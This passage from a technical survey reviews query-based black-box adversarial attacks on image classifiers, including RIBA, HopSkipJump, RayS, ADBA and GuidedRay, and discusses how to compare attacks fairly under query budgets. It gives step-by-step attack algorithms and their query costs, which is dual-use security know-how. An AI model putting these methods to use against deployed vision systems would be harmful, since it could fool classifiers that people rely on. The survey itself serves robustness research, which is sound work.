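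NAttack uses many queries, with 300 per iteration and up to 600 iterations, for a maximum of 180,000. A single iteration uses more queries than Square Attack's average for a whole untargeted attack on Inception v3 at 0.05. Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict a good starting mean from the image, which cut the time for an ImageNet attack from 71 to 48 seconds. But the network was trained on adversarial examples from earlier NAttack runs, which also required queries.

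### RIBA: many updates per query

NAttack discards each answer after using it for one update of the mean. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, a method that keeps every answer and reuses it throughout the attack. RIBA is based on soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high reward. Here the action is a perturbation, and the reward is the negative margin loss, computed from log probabilities.

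RIBA has three parts. The actor is the search distribution, a normal distribution with a learned mean and width for each of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The critic predicts the reward of a perturbation, using a network with one hidden layer of six neurons. The replay buffer stores every perturbation tried with its actual reward. The attack makes five random queries to fill the buffer, then repeats these steps.

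1. Draw a perturbation δ from the actor and query the image x + ε · tanh(δ), clipped to valid pixel values. Stop if the classifier gets it wrong.
2. Add δ and its reward to the buffer.
3. Update the critic 40 times on samples from the buffer, to reduce the squared error of its predictions.
4. Update the actor 120 times, to raise the reward that the critic predicts for its perturbations. A second term in the objective keeps the distribution from narrowing too quickly.

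Steps 3 and 4 need no queries. The critic is in effect a tiny surrogate model that the attacker trains from scratch for each image, using only the answers already received. An attack of 107 queries involves about 17,000 internal updates. Because one action never affects the next, the method doesn't need much of what reinforcement learning usually requires, and it is close to NAttack with a critic added.

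Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack on all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, with a limit of 8/255, and on 1,000 ImageNet images for each of two other networks, with a limit of 0.05. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average and median number of queries over successful attacks:

| Network | RIBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 107, 50 | 100%, 147, 67 |
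| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.2%, 239, 66 | 99.6%, 221, 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 100%, 311, 79 | 99.9%, 204, 102 |

RIBA is clearly ahead on CIFAR-10, where it needs 27% fewer queries on average. However, Krone and colleagues tuned all of RIBA's settings on the CIFAR-10 network, while they ran Square Attack with its recommended settings. They used almost the same RIBA settings on ImageNet, so tuning them there might improve its results.

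On Inception v3, Square Attack leads on all three measures. If failures count as 10,000 queries, it averages about 260 queries, against 317 for RIBA. RIBA needs fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images, with an average of 2,069 against 2,779 and a median of 1,484 against 2,442. Square Attack therefore needs far fewer on the other 95%, roughly 90 against 140. However, RIBA's advantage on hard images does not seem to be general. On ViT-B/16 it has the lower median but the higher average, so it must need more queries than Square Attack on some of the harder images.

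Krone and colleagues attribute the results on ViT-B/16 to Square Attack's initial stripes, a pattern chosen for convolutional networks. A vision transformer processes an image in patches instead of sliding small filters over it, so the stripes may have less effect. The medians fit this explanation, since Square Attack's rises from 31 on Inception v3 to 102 on the transformer, while RIBA's rises only from 66 to 79. Square Attack's average is slightly lower on the transformer, which suggests that the later squares still work well.

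This evidence is indirect, because the two networks differ in more than their sensitivity to stripes. Krone and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by running Square Attack on ViT-B/16 from both stripes and random noise. Andriushchenko and colleagues made the only direct comparison of the two starts, and they used the convolutional ResNet-50.

RIBA also loses little efficiency when it makes fewer updates. In tests on 200 CIFAR-10 images, cutting the actor's updates from 120 to 20 per query raised the average number of queries from 107 to 120. But removing the logarithm from the reward raised the average to 579, because small changes in a probability near 0 or 1 then barely affect the reward. Letting the actor's distribution narrow as far as soft actor-critic normally allows raised it to 306.

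The attacker can also draw several perturbations before each round of updates and submit them together. With batches of 8, the average attack took 24 rounds instead of 107, but used about 190 queries in total. With batches of 64, it took 13 rounds and about 830 queries. Batching helps an attacker who is short of time, but not one who pays per image. GenAttack, QuEry Attack, NES and NAttack can also submit images in batches, although Krone and colleagues call this ability unique to RIBA.

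### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation makes fuller use of past answers by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results of all queries so far. For any untried image, the model predicts the loss and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the two, giving high values to images whose predicted loss is promising or very uncertain. The attacker queries the image with the highest value, updates the model and repeats.

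This works well when searching over a handful of numbers, but not thousands. The volume of the search space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a few thousand queries leave almost all of it unexplored and the model's predictions uncertain nearly everywhere. Meunier and colleagues ruled the method out because the implementation available to them starts with a number of queries proportional to the number of dimensions. At one query per dimension, a 50-by-50 grid in three colours would take 7,500 of a 10,000-query budget before the search began. Computation is also an obstacle, because the time needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of queries. Going from 341 queries to 10,000 multiplies it by about 25,000.

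*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses the Gaussian process only near the current image instead of modelling the whole space. A Gaussian process for the loss also implies a probability distribution for its gradient, which the attacker never observes. GRAPE first makes five queries, chosen to reduce uncertainty about the gradient as much as possible. It then takes up to 30 steps, updating the model after each one.

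Each step follows the direction with the largest expected decrease in the loss, given that the loss does decrease. An earlier method chose the direction most likely to lower the loss, however slightly. Suppose the slope has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in one direction, and a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in another. Both directions have a 97.7% chance of lowering the loss, but the expected decrease per unit of distance, given a decrease, is about 2.1 in the first and 0.21 in the second. On MNIST, the earlier method took an average of 827 queries. The new rule took 371 with five random exploratory queries, and 216 when those five were chosen carefully.

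On CIFAR-10, GRAPE averaged 341 queries against a ResNet-18. Standard Bayesian optimisation took 2,563 and random search 3,222, so with about 1,000 dimensions the global model saved only a fifth of the queries. (These averages count a failure as the full budget of 4,000.)

Suwandi and Yin compared GRAPE only with random search and other Bayesian optimisers. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. In Krone and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-18 at 8/255, Square Attack averaged 147 queries and RIBA 107. The two experiments used separately trained networks, but a much looser limit should make an attack easier, so GRAPE is unlikely to be competitive as an image attack.

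## Attacks that see only the predicted label

All the attacks described so far compare losses, which an attacker who sees only the label cannot compute. A finite difference of labels is zero almost everywhere, and evolutionary search cannot rank candidates with the same label by how close they are to fooling the classifier.

The predicted label is informative only when an image is on or extremely close to the decision boundary between two classes. A small random step from an image on the boundary is about equally likely to land on either side, and the label shows which. A 224-by-224 photograph has 150,528 values, so a random step of length δ typically moves the image only δ/√150,528, or about δ/388, towards or away from the boundary, and the rest of the step runs parallel to it. If the image is much further than δ/388 from the boundary, the classifier returns the same label for almost every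 step.

Label-only attackers usually start with a misclassified image and move it towards the original. The starting image can be random noise for an untargeted attack, or a photograph of the chosen class for a targeted one. Attackers normally try to reduce the l2 or l-infinity distance to the original, although they could use a perceptual distance instead.

### Boundary Attack: a random walk

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It was the first attack using only the predicted label to work on ImageNet.

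1. Draw random noise and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Add it to the current image, and adjust the result so that its distance from the original stays the same. Query this sideways step.
3. If the classifier is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if the classifier is still wrong, and otherwise return to the old one.

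The attacker adjusts both step sizes. Where the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens them. The inward step shrinks as the image approaches the closest point to the original that it can reach, and the attack has converged when that step reaches zero.

The final images are about as close to the originals as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared l2 distance was less than half that of one strong white-box attack and a third larger than that of another. Convergence took about 1.2 million queries per image, but an attacker who only wants a convincing picture can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the attack gradually turned a picture of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture clearly showed a cat with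 no trace of the dog, but the classifier still labeled it "Dalmatian".

### HopSkipJump: a gradient from yes-or-no answers

A rejected step in Boundary Attack provides no information except that it failed. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the failures as well. The function φ(x′) is 1 if the classifier gets x′ wrong (or, in a targeted attack, predicts the chosen class) and −1 otherwise. Iteration t has three parts.

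1. Search along the line between the current image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image x lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Draw B random directions u_1, …, u_B of length 1, query x + δu_b for each, and compute

   g = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

   where φ̄ is the average of the B answers.
3. Move x along g, by a distance equal to its current distance from the original divided by √t. If the classifier gets the result right, halve the step and try again.

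The estimate adds up the directions that led to a wrong answer and subtracts those that led to a right one, so it points away from the correct class. Because x lies slightly past the boundary, wrong answers are a little more common, and subtracting φ̄ corrects for this. Step 3 moves the image deeper into the wrong region, and the next search brings it back to a different point on the boundary, normally closer to the original. For l-infinity attacks, the attacker moves along the sign of each entry of g and searches by clipping the perturbation instead of following a straight line.

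In the two-value example used for NES, the gradient was (2, −1) and the directions were (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1.5), with slopes of 1 and −2.5. If this is the gradient of the attacker's progress, and we leave out the scaling of the directions to length 1, a label-only attacker at the boundary learns only "wrong" for the first direction and "right" for the second. The estimate is (1, 1) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −0.5), and both signs match the gradient's.

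Replacing slopes with yes-or-no answers costs surprisingly little. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate the expected squared cosine between the true gradient and an estimate made from only the signs of the slopes along q perpendicular directions:

(1/d) · (2/π · (q − 1) + 1)

With exact slopes, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be q/d, where q is the number of directions tested and d is the number of values in the image. For 100 directions and 150,528 values, the cosine is about 0.021 with labels alone and 0.026 with exact slopes. At the boundary, an attacker who sees only labels therefore needs about 1.6 times as many queries for an equally good estimate. Most of the other extra queries are probably spent getting back towards the original from a starting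 image that looks nothing like it.

### Counting the queries in one iteration

For an l2 attack on a 224-by-224 image, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set the random step length δ to 1/d of the current distance from the original. Such a step moves about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary, so the search in part 1 has to locate the boundary to within d^(−3/2) of the current distance, or about one part in 58 million. This takes 26 halvings with one query each. The gradient estimate uses 100 · √t queries. The step in part 3 takes one query, plus one each time its length is halved.

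| Iteration | Finding the boundary | Estimating the gradient | Choosing the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 100 | 1 | 127 |
| 4 | 26 | 200 | 1 | 227 |
| 25 | 26 | 500 | 1 | 527 |

If the first step length tried always works, 1,000 queries allow about 5 iterations and 10,000 allow about 26. The attack uses most of its queries to estimate gradients, and the attacker can submit those queries in batches.

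### Distance after a fixed number of queries

A score-based attack ends when the classifier makes a mistake, so its natural result is a number of queries. A label-only attack begins with a mistake, and only the distance improves. Papers on these attacks therefore usually plot a distortion curve, which shows the median distance after each number of queries. Chen and colleagues report these medians for 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50:

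| Attack | Norm | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | l2 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | l2 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | l2 | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | l2 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | l-infinity | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | l-infinity | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

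None of these numbers can be compared directly with a score-based average such as Square Attack's 73 queries on ResNet-50. Converting them requires fixing a distance limit in the same norm and recording, for each image, the first query at which the distance falls below that limit. These records give a success rate and a query count for any query budget.

The median distances alone give only a rough estimate of how many queries an attack needs. When the median falls below the limit, the attack has succeeded on half the images. HopSkipJump reaches this point for the usual l-infinity limit of 0.05 somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, probably near the lower end. Square Attack reached it within 11 queries. In targeted l2 attacks, HopSkipJump's median is still twice the usual limit of 5 after 20,000 queries. We cannot calculate the average number of queries from the medians, because it depends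 heavily on the hardest images.

### CMA-ES with labels

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) presents DACES, an untargeted l2 attack that runs diagonal CMA-ES using only predicted labels. The search minimises the l2 distance from the original image, plus a very large penalty for any candidate that the classifier still labels correctly. If every candidate receives the penalty, it does not affect their ranking, and the search favours the smallest changes.

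DACES avoids this without starting from a distant image. It keeps the search distribution centred on the original and widens it every generation until some of its 23 candidates fool the classifier. Ordinary CMA-ES then begins. To save queries, the attacker at first checks only the candidate closest to the original. Once the classifier classifies that candidate correctly, the search must be near the boundary, and the attacker checks about six candidates per generation and eventually all 23. Checking fewer candidates early on allows 80% more generations within the same query budget.

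Duwe, Münz and Hoos gave each attack 30,000 queries on 200 images per network and measured the area under the distortion curve. Dividing the area by 30,000 gives the average distance over the whole attack. DACES had the lowest average across seven ImageNet networks (4.9), followed by HopSkipJump (6.2). Much of that lead comes from two of the three adversarially trained networks. On the other four, DACES averaged 4.4 and HopSkipJump 4.6. CGBA, which searches along a semicircle between the original and a misclassified image, did much better than both on the vision transformer (3.4, against 7.1 for DACES) but had the worst average over all seven networks.

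According to the abstract, DACES also has the best average performance on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but in the results table it ranks behind both CGBA and HopSkipJump. DACES has a clearer advantage in speed, with an ImageNet attack taking 25 seconds on a graphics processor, a third of the time of the next fastest attack tested on the same hardware.

### RayS: searching over directions

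*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) treats an untargeted l-infinity attack as a search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, and does not estimate a gradient. As in SignHunter, a direction is a list of signs, and every value in the image changes by the same amount r. The distance to the boundary along a direction is the smallest r at which the classifier mislabels the image.

1. Start with all plus signs, which brighten the whole image, and find the boundary by repeated halving.
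2. Flip the signs in one block of values, and query the new direction at the best r so far.
3. If the classifier is right, discard the flip. The boundary must be further away in this direction, provided that the ray crosses it only once.
4. If the classifier is wrong, the boundary is at least as close. Find it by repeated halving and keep the flip if r has fallen.
5. After testing every block, cut the blocks in half and repeat. Stop when r is within the limit.

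Most of the efficiency comes from step 3, which uses only one query to reject a bad direction. RayS has no step size or other setting to tune.

Chen and Gu report success rates within a fixed perturbation limit, so their results need no conversion. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded against Inception v3 on 98.9% of images and averaged 748 queries per success. HopSkipJump averaged 652 queries per success but succeeded on 23.7% of images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages rise to about 850 for RayS and 7,800 for HopSkipJump.

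Chen and Gu's figures for HopSkipJump are hard to reconcile with its original paper. On ResNet-50, they found that it produced adversarial examples within 0.05 for only 19.9% of images in 10,000 queries, while the original paper's medians above imply more than half within 5,000. The original test used only 100 images from ten classes, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The implementations may have differed, so RayS's lead over HopSkipJump may be overstated.

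### ADBA: comparing two directions

RayS needs about 10 queries to find the boundary to within 0.001 each time a flip passes the first check. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these searches, because the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately and queries both new directions at the current r. If the classifier is right both times, the attacker keeps the old direction. If it is wrong for only one, the attacker switches to that direction. If it is wrong for both, the attacker tries a smaller r and keeps adjusting it until the classifier is wrong for only one.

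Suppose the boundary distances of the two directions are independent draws from the same distribution, and the attacker tests both at its median. Each direction then fools the classifier with probability 1/2, so the answers differ with probability

2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2

The comparison therefore takes two rounds of two queries each on average, or four queries. Wang and colleagues fit the distribution in advance and call this version ADBA-md. The simpler version, ADBA, tries the midpoint of the remaining range instead of the median. The midpoint is usually lower, because most boundary distances lie close to the current r. In practice, ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison and ADBA 4.3 to 4.8. These averages include comparisons that end after two queries because neither direction works, so they are not a direct test of the derivation.

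The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images per network, a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average and median number of queries over successful attacks:

| Network | RayS | ADBA | ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100%, 470, 295 | 100%, 237, 119 | 100%, 198, 115 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.8%, 1,244, 721 | 99.1%, 794, 332 | 99.5%, 686, 273 |
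| Inception v3 | 98.8%, 672, 339 | 99.8%, 449, 149 | 99.8%, 377, 148 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.8%, 1,005, 414 | 98.9%, 694, 202 | 99.7%, 629, 188 |

On Inception v3, ADBA-md needs about twice as many queries on average as Square Attack did under the same limit (377 against 197), and about six times as many at the median (148 against 24). Losing access to the scores therefore increases the number of queries in untargeted l-infinity attacks much less than the early results suggested. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md needs about nine times as many queries on average. Some of this gap may come from the particular network used, since RayS averaged 574 queries on ResNet-50 in its own paper, less than half its average here.

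Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, call ADBA the state of the art for untargeted l-infinity attacks and improve its starting direction. They measure how strongly each frequency varies across small blocks of the photograph, draw random noise with the same mix of frequencies, and use the signs of that noise as the starting direction. Choosing the direction this way takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the average distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.078, compared with at least 0.35 for the starting directions of RayS and ADBA. Even before any search over directions, the median distance was 0.069, not far above the usual limit on perturbation size.

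### GuidedRay: finding a start for targeted attacks

Brightening an image enough nearly always changes its label, but rarely to one particular class out of 1,000. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested RayS as a targeted attack on ImageNet and found that it never succeeded within 5,000 queries. RayS starts with an all-plus direction, which brightens every pixel, and flips the signs of blocks within it. The resulting directions are nearly identical (average cosine 0.96), so if one fails to reach the chosen class, the others probably will too.

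GuidedRay starts from a reference photograph of the chosen class. The attacker alters it at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours, then records whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the image under attack. These signs form a direction. The attacker tests it with a single query, moving every value of the attacked image in that direction by the root-mean-square difference between the two images. If the classifier predicts the chosen class, the attacker continues with the RayS search. If not, the attacker alters the reference again and tests the new direction.

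Yuan, Shen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per dataset, with one reference photograph for each. The table gives success rates by query budget. Bounce is a 2024 attack that, like HopSkipJump, estimates the boundary's orientation.

| Dataset, network and l-infinity limit | Attack | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
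| | Bounce | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121, 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| | RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is four times the usual one and lets each pixel value change by up to 51 levels out of 255, so the perturbations can be plainly visible. Even with this limit, the best attack fails on most images.

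Nearly all of these failures seem to happen before the RayS search begins. In a separate test with 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a usable starting direction for only 42.0% of the ImageNet images, barely more than the 40.2% on which the whole attack succeeded. With ten reference photographs, it found one for 75.1%, and the attack succeeded on 71.4% within 5,000 queries. With 30 references, the success rate reached 77.4%. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where a starting direction is easy to find, Yuan and colleagues measured almost no difference between GuidedRay and RayS (93.9% against 93.4% success after 5,000 queries, with a limit of 0.03).

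## Comparing attacks under a query budget

Many of the query counts above come from the same kind of experiment. Researchers run each attack on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the target classifier labels correctly, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image and limiting the perturbation to the usual 0.05 in l-infinity norm or 5 in l2 norm. They then report the failure rate and the mean and median number of queries used by successful attacks. Targeted attacks often get 100,000 queries.

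Two papers can follow this protocol and still report numbers that are not comparable, because the averages exclude failed attacks and the protocol does not specify many other settings.

### Why averages over successes mislead

Suppose attack A fools the classifier on 90 of 100 images, using 100 queries on each, and fails on the other ten. Attack B matches A on those 90 images and also succeeds on the other ten, using 5,000 queries on each. B is the better attack, but its average query count over successful attacks is 590, compared with 100 for A.

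Something similar happened when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared three l2 attacks on Inception v3. The last column is calculated from the others, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Failures | Average queries, successes only | Median queries, successes only | Average with failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 660 | 2,320 |
| SimBA, cosines | 35.5% | 651 | 564 | 3,970 |
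| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 | 1,730 |

On the images where all three attacks succeed, Square Attack averages 352 queries and SimBA averages 647. If each attack's queries are instead averaged over all the images it succeeds on, SimBA needs 41% fewer than Square Attack, but this average leaves out failures, and SimBA fails on five times as many images.

SimBA's average barely changes (from 651 to 647), which suggests that the other two attacks also succeed on nearly all the images where SimBA does. Square Attack's average falls by two-thirds because its original average of 1,100 includes many images on which SimBA failed. If the shared images make up about 64% of the total, Square Attack needed roughly 2,800 queries on average for its other successes.

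Averaging only over successes can also favour Square Attack. In targeted l2 attacks on 200 images, with a budget of 60,000 queries, Square Attack had the lowest such average, at 19,794 queries, but failed on 33.5% of the images. Bandits averaged 20,489 and failed on 24.5%. If each failure counts as 60,000 queries, Bandits has the lower average, at about 30,200 against 33,300 for Square Attack.

The median number of iterations over successful attacks can also mislead. Switching to a target class raised the success rate of Square Attack with cross-entropy loss from 85% to 98%, but it also raised this median from 335 to 756. Tariolle and Yger attribute the increase to the 13 extra successes, which were on hard images that took a long time. That may be only part of the reason, because the margin loss gave a similar success rate with a median of 366.

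### Ways to include the failures

Comparing attacks only on the images where they all succeed removes the bias, but it also removes the hard images. The result also depends on which attacks are compared, because adding one weak attack can shrink the shared set to the easiest images and change the other attacks' averages.

Counting each failure as the full budget keeps every image in the average. Tariolle and Yger call the result a censored mean, because the true query count for a failed image is unknown but at least as large as the budget. But the average then depends heavily on the budget. If SimBA had been allowed 100,000 queries per image in the l2 test and still failed on 35.5%, its average would have risen from about 4,000 to about 36,000. A real attacker would also stop once SimBA had stalled at the perturbation limit, rather than use the full budget.

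The most informative option is a curve that shows, for every number of queries q, the share S(q) of images on which the attack has succeeded by then. Its height at the end is the success rate. The area above it, up to a budget of B queries, is the average with each failure counted as B:

average = sum over q from 0 to B − 1 of (1 − S(q))

This works because each image adds to the sum until the attack succeeds on it. For attack A in the example, all the images remain for the first 100 queries and a tenth remain for the other 9,900, so the average is 100 + 990 = 1,090. For attack B, it is 100 + 490 = 590.

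If one attack's curve of success rate against queries is above another's everywhere, it is the better attack at every budget. In l-infinity attacks on Inception v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above every other attack's between 100 and 1,000 queries. By 10,000 queries, its lead over SignHunter was only 0.7 points, so a table of final success rates would not show most of the difference.

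*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a related benchmark for white-box attacks, AttackBench, which compares perturbation sizes by measuring how close each attack comes to the best result from any tested attack. Its query budget counts forward passes and gradient computations. Label-only attacks could be scored in the same way, since they also try to shrink the perturbation.

### How settings change the result

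Bandits shows how far results for one attack can differ. With a limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it failed on 3.4% of images against Inception v3 and 1.4% against ResNet-50. Tariolle and Yger used a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) and 5,000 iterations, and Bandits succeeded on only 25% to 49% of images:

| Network | Bandits success rate at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49% |
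| AlexNet | 47% |
| ResNet-18 | 37% |
| ViT-B/16 | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | 25% |

The smaller budget cannot explain much of this. Successful Bandits attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 727 queries in the earlier test, so at most about 15% of them (727/5,000) can have needed more than 5,000. The tighter limit does not seem to be enough to explain it either, because Bandits still succeeded on 72.4% of images when Moon and colleagues tested it on Inception v3 with a limit of 0.01, a third of Tariolle and Yger's.

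The implementation and its settings are therefore likely causes. The networks may also differ, since two networks with the same architecture can have different weights. Tariolle and Yger's ResNet-50 seems unusually hard to attack. Square Attack with the margin loss averaged 1,453 iterations against it at 8/255, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 652 queries for a ResNet-50 at half that limit. So the 2026 figures are weak evidence that Bandits itself is a poor attack.

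Tariolle and Yger set their budgets in iterations rather than queries. They count one query per iteration for Bandits, although each iteration of the published algorithm takes two. For SimBA, 10,000 iterations can use up to about 15,000 queries. A budget of 10,000 queries allows 10,000 iterations of Square Attack, but only 200 of NES at 50 queries per iteration and 33 of NAttack.

Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule scaled to the declared query budget, so researchers who compare attacks at several budgets should run it separately for each one. After 500 queries on a 224-pixel image, the squares are 18 pixels wide if the budget is 10,000 and 6 pixels wide if it is 1,000. Tariolle and Yger kept the budget fixed within each experiment for this reason.

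The Torchattacks library's version of Square Attack has a default perturbation limit of 8/255 and a budget of 5,000 queries. As in AutoAttack, its first squares cover 80% of the image, so on a 224-pixel image they are 200 pixels wide, compared with 50 in the original paper. Its smallest squares are 9 pixels wide instead of 3. The library also applies the budget to each restart separately, so ten restarts can use 50,000 queries. A researcher who runs these defaults and cites the original paper has tested a noticeably different attack from the one cited.

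Users of the library can also replace the margin loss with cross-entropy, a change that lowered Square Attack's success rate by almost 14 percentage points in Tariolle and Yger's test on ResNet-50.

Tuning an attack's settings on the target classifier takes queries, but papers do not normally include these queries in the attack's total. Andriushchenko and colleagues used one starting square size for all three networks in each norm, but gave SimBA the settings its developers recommend for each network. Zheng and colleagues used the settings from each attack's original paper where it provided them. For other datasets and networks, they searched for settings that worked and then kept them fixed across types of attack.

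Many papers take figures for competing attacks from earlier publications, which may have used different images or code. Gupta and colleagues put such figures in one table and the results of their own reruns under matched conditions in another. Rerunning an attack can also uncover mistakes. The bug that Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed in the Bandits code had affected the l2 results too, and fixing it lowered the attack's failure rate on VGG-16 from 17.2% to 10.2%.

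Random seeds make little difference to the average query count on ordinary ImageNet networks. Over ten runs on ResNet-50, the l2 version of Square Attack averaged 638 queries, with a standard deviation of 12. On an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, the l-infinity version averaged 299 queries, with a standard deviation of 47, so a single run is less reliable there.

The number of images usually matters more. A success rate p measured on n images has a standard error of

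√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 43% success rate is about 5 percentage points with 100 images and 1.6 with 1,000. Testing every attack on the same images gives more precise estimates of the differences between attacks. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and found that the attacks ranked the same on every set, even though results varied widely between individual images.

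### Giving every attack the same information

A comparison can also be unfair because one attacker knows more than another. Suya and colleagues sort 164 attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what its responses contain, how closely the attacker's own data matches the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They argue that researchers should compare attacks within the same category, or adapt the older attacks to use the extra information.

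Suya and colleagues tested this on ODS-RGF, a version of RGF that takes its search directions from surrogate models. In its original evaluation, ODS-RGF beat Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. They built a simple alternative called Hybrid-Square, which creates adversarial examples on the same four surrogates, submits them to the target, and runs Square Attack if they fail.

| Attack | Use of the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
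|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | transfer attack first | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. If Square Attack needed its usual 2,317 queries on the images where Hybrid-Square's transfer attack failed, the transfer attack can have failed on only about 5% of images. So for most images, it was unnecessary to use the surrogates' gradients to guide a long search.

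Researchers should also include baselines that use less information than the new attack. Suya and colleagues' adaptation of Square Attack to the top-score setting easily beat the only earlier attack for that setting. It would have looked like a clear advance without the comparison to a label-only attack, which mostly outperformed the attacks with access to the top score.

Query counts leave out the attacker's computing time. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation. The Bayesian attack had the higher success rate when queries were few, but RayS succeeded on far more images in the same computing time. An attacker who pays for each query might prefer the Bayesian attack, while one with free access to the classifier would choose RayS. When the classifier returned full scores, Square Attack beat the Bayesian method on both measures.

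Transfer attacks run entirely on the surrogate, and their ranking can reverse when they are compared at equal computing time instead of equal iterations. After 100 iterations, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM runs almost twice as fast, and it was ahead when both had the same amount of time.

Suya and colleagues also recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks, tighter limits and adversarially trained networks. In easy tests nearly every attack succeeds, so it is hard to tell from success rates which is better. Square Attack's random starting pattern alone fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of images.

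### BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues reran 29 query-based attacks from 2017 to 2023 in one codebase, BlackboxBench. Sixteen of the attacks use the classifier's scores, and 13 use only its labels. The ImageNet tests used 1,000 images, one per class, with perturbations limited to 0.03 in the l-infinity norm and 3 in the l2 norm. Untargeted attacks were allowed 10,000 queries and targeted attacks 100,000. The target class was the one in the middle of the classifier's ranking for each image.

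The best score-based and label-only attacks both use surrogate models. Among score-based attacks, MCG came first in both targeted and untargeted tests. It improves its search with information from other images and from surrogate models. P-RGF was close behind. Square Attack was the best random search method, and SignHunter was the best of those that Zheng and colleagues classify as gradient estimation. Among label-only attacks, CISA had the highest success rate and the fewest queries on average in all four combinations of norm and goal. CISA uses a surrogate to approximate the target's gradient and adjusts its step size during the search. RayS was the best label-only random search method.

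BlackboxBench's ranking of P-RGF above Square Attack is surprising. In its original tests on ResNet-50, P-RGF with tiles averaged 388 queries at a perturbation limit of 0.05, whereas Square Attack averaged 73. BlackboxBench uses a tighter limit, and its surrogates and implementation may also differ from the originals.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the l-infinity limit for score-based attacks on ResNet-50. They conclude that four surrogate-assisted attacks, including MCG and P-RGF, beat the others at every limit. At 1/255, however, MCG and Square Attack tied for the highest success rate at 31%, and Parsimonious reached 27%. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack succeeded on all of them. Any advantage from surrogates must therefore appear mainly between these two limits, or in the number of queries.

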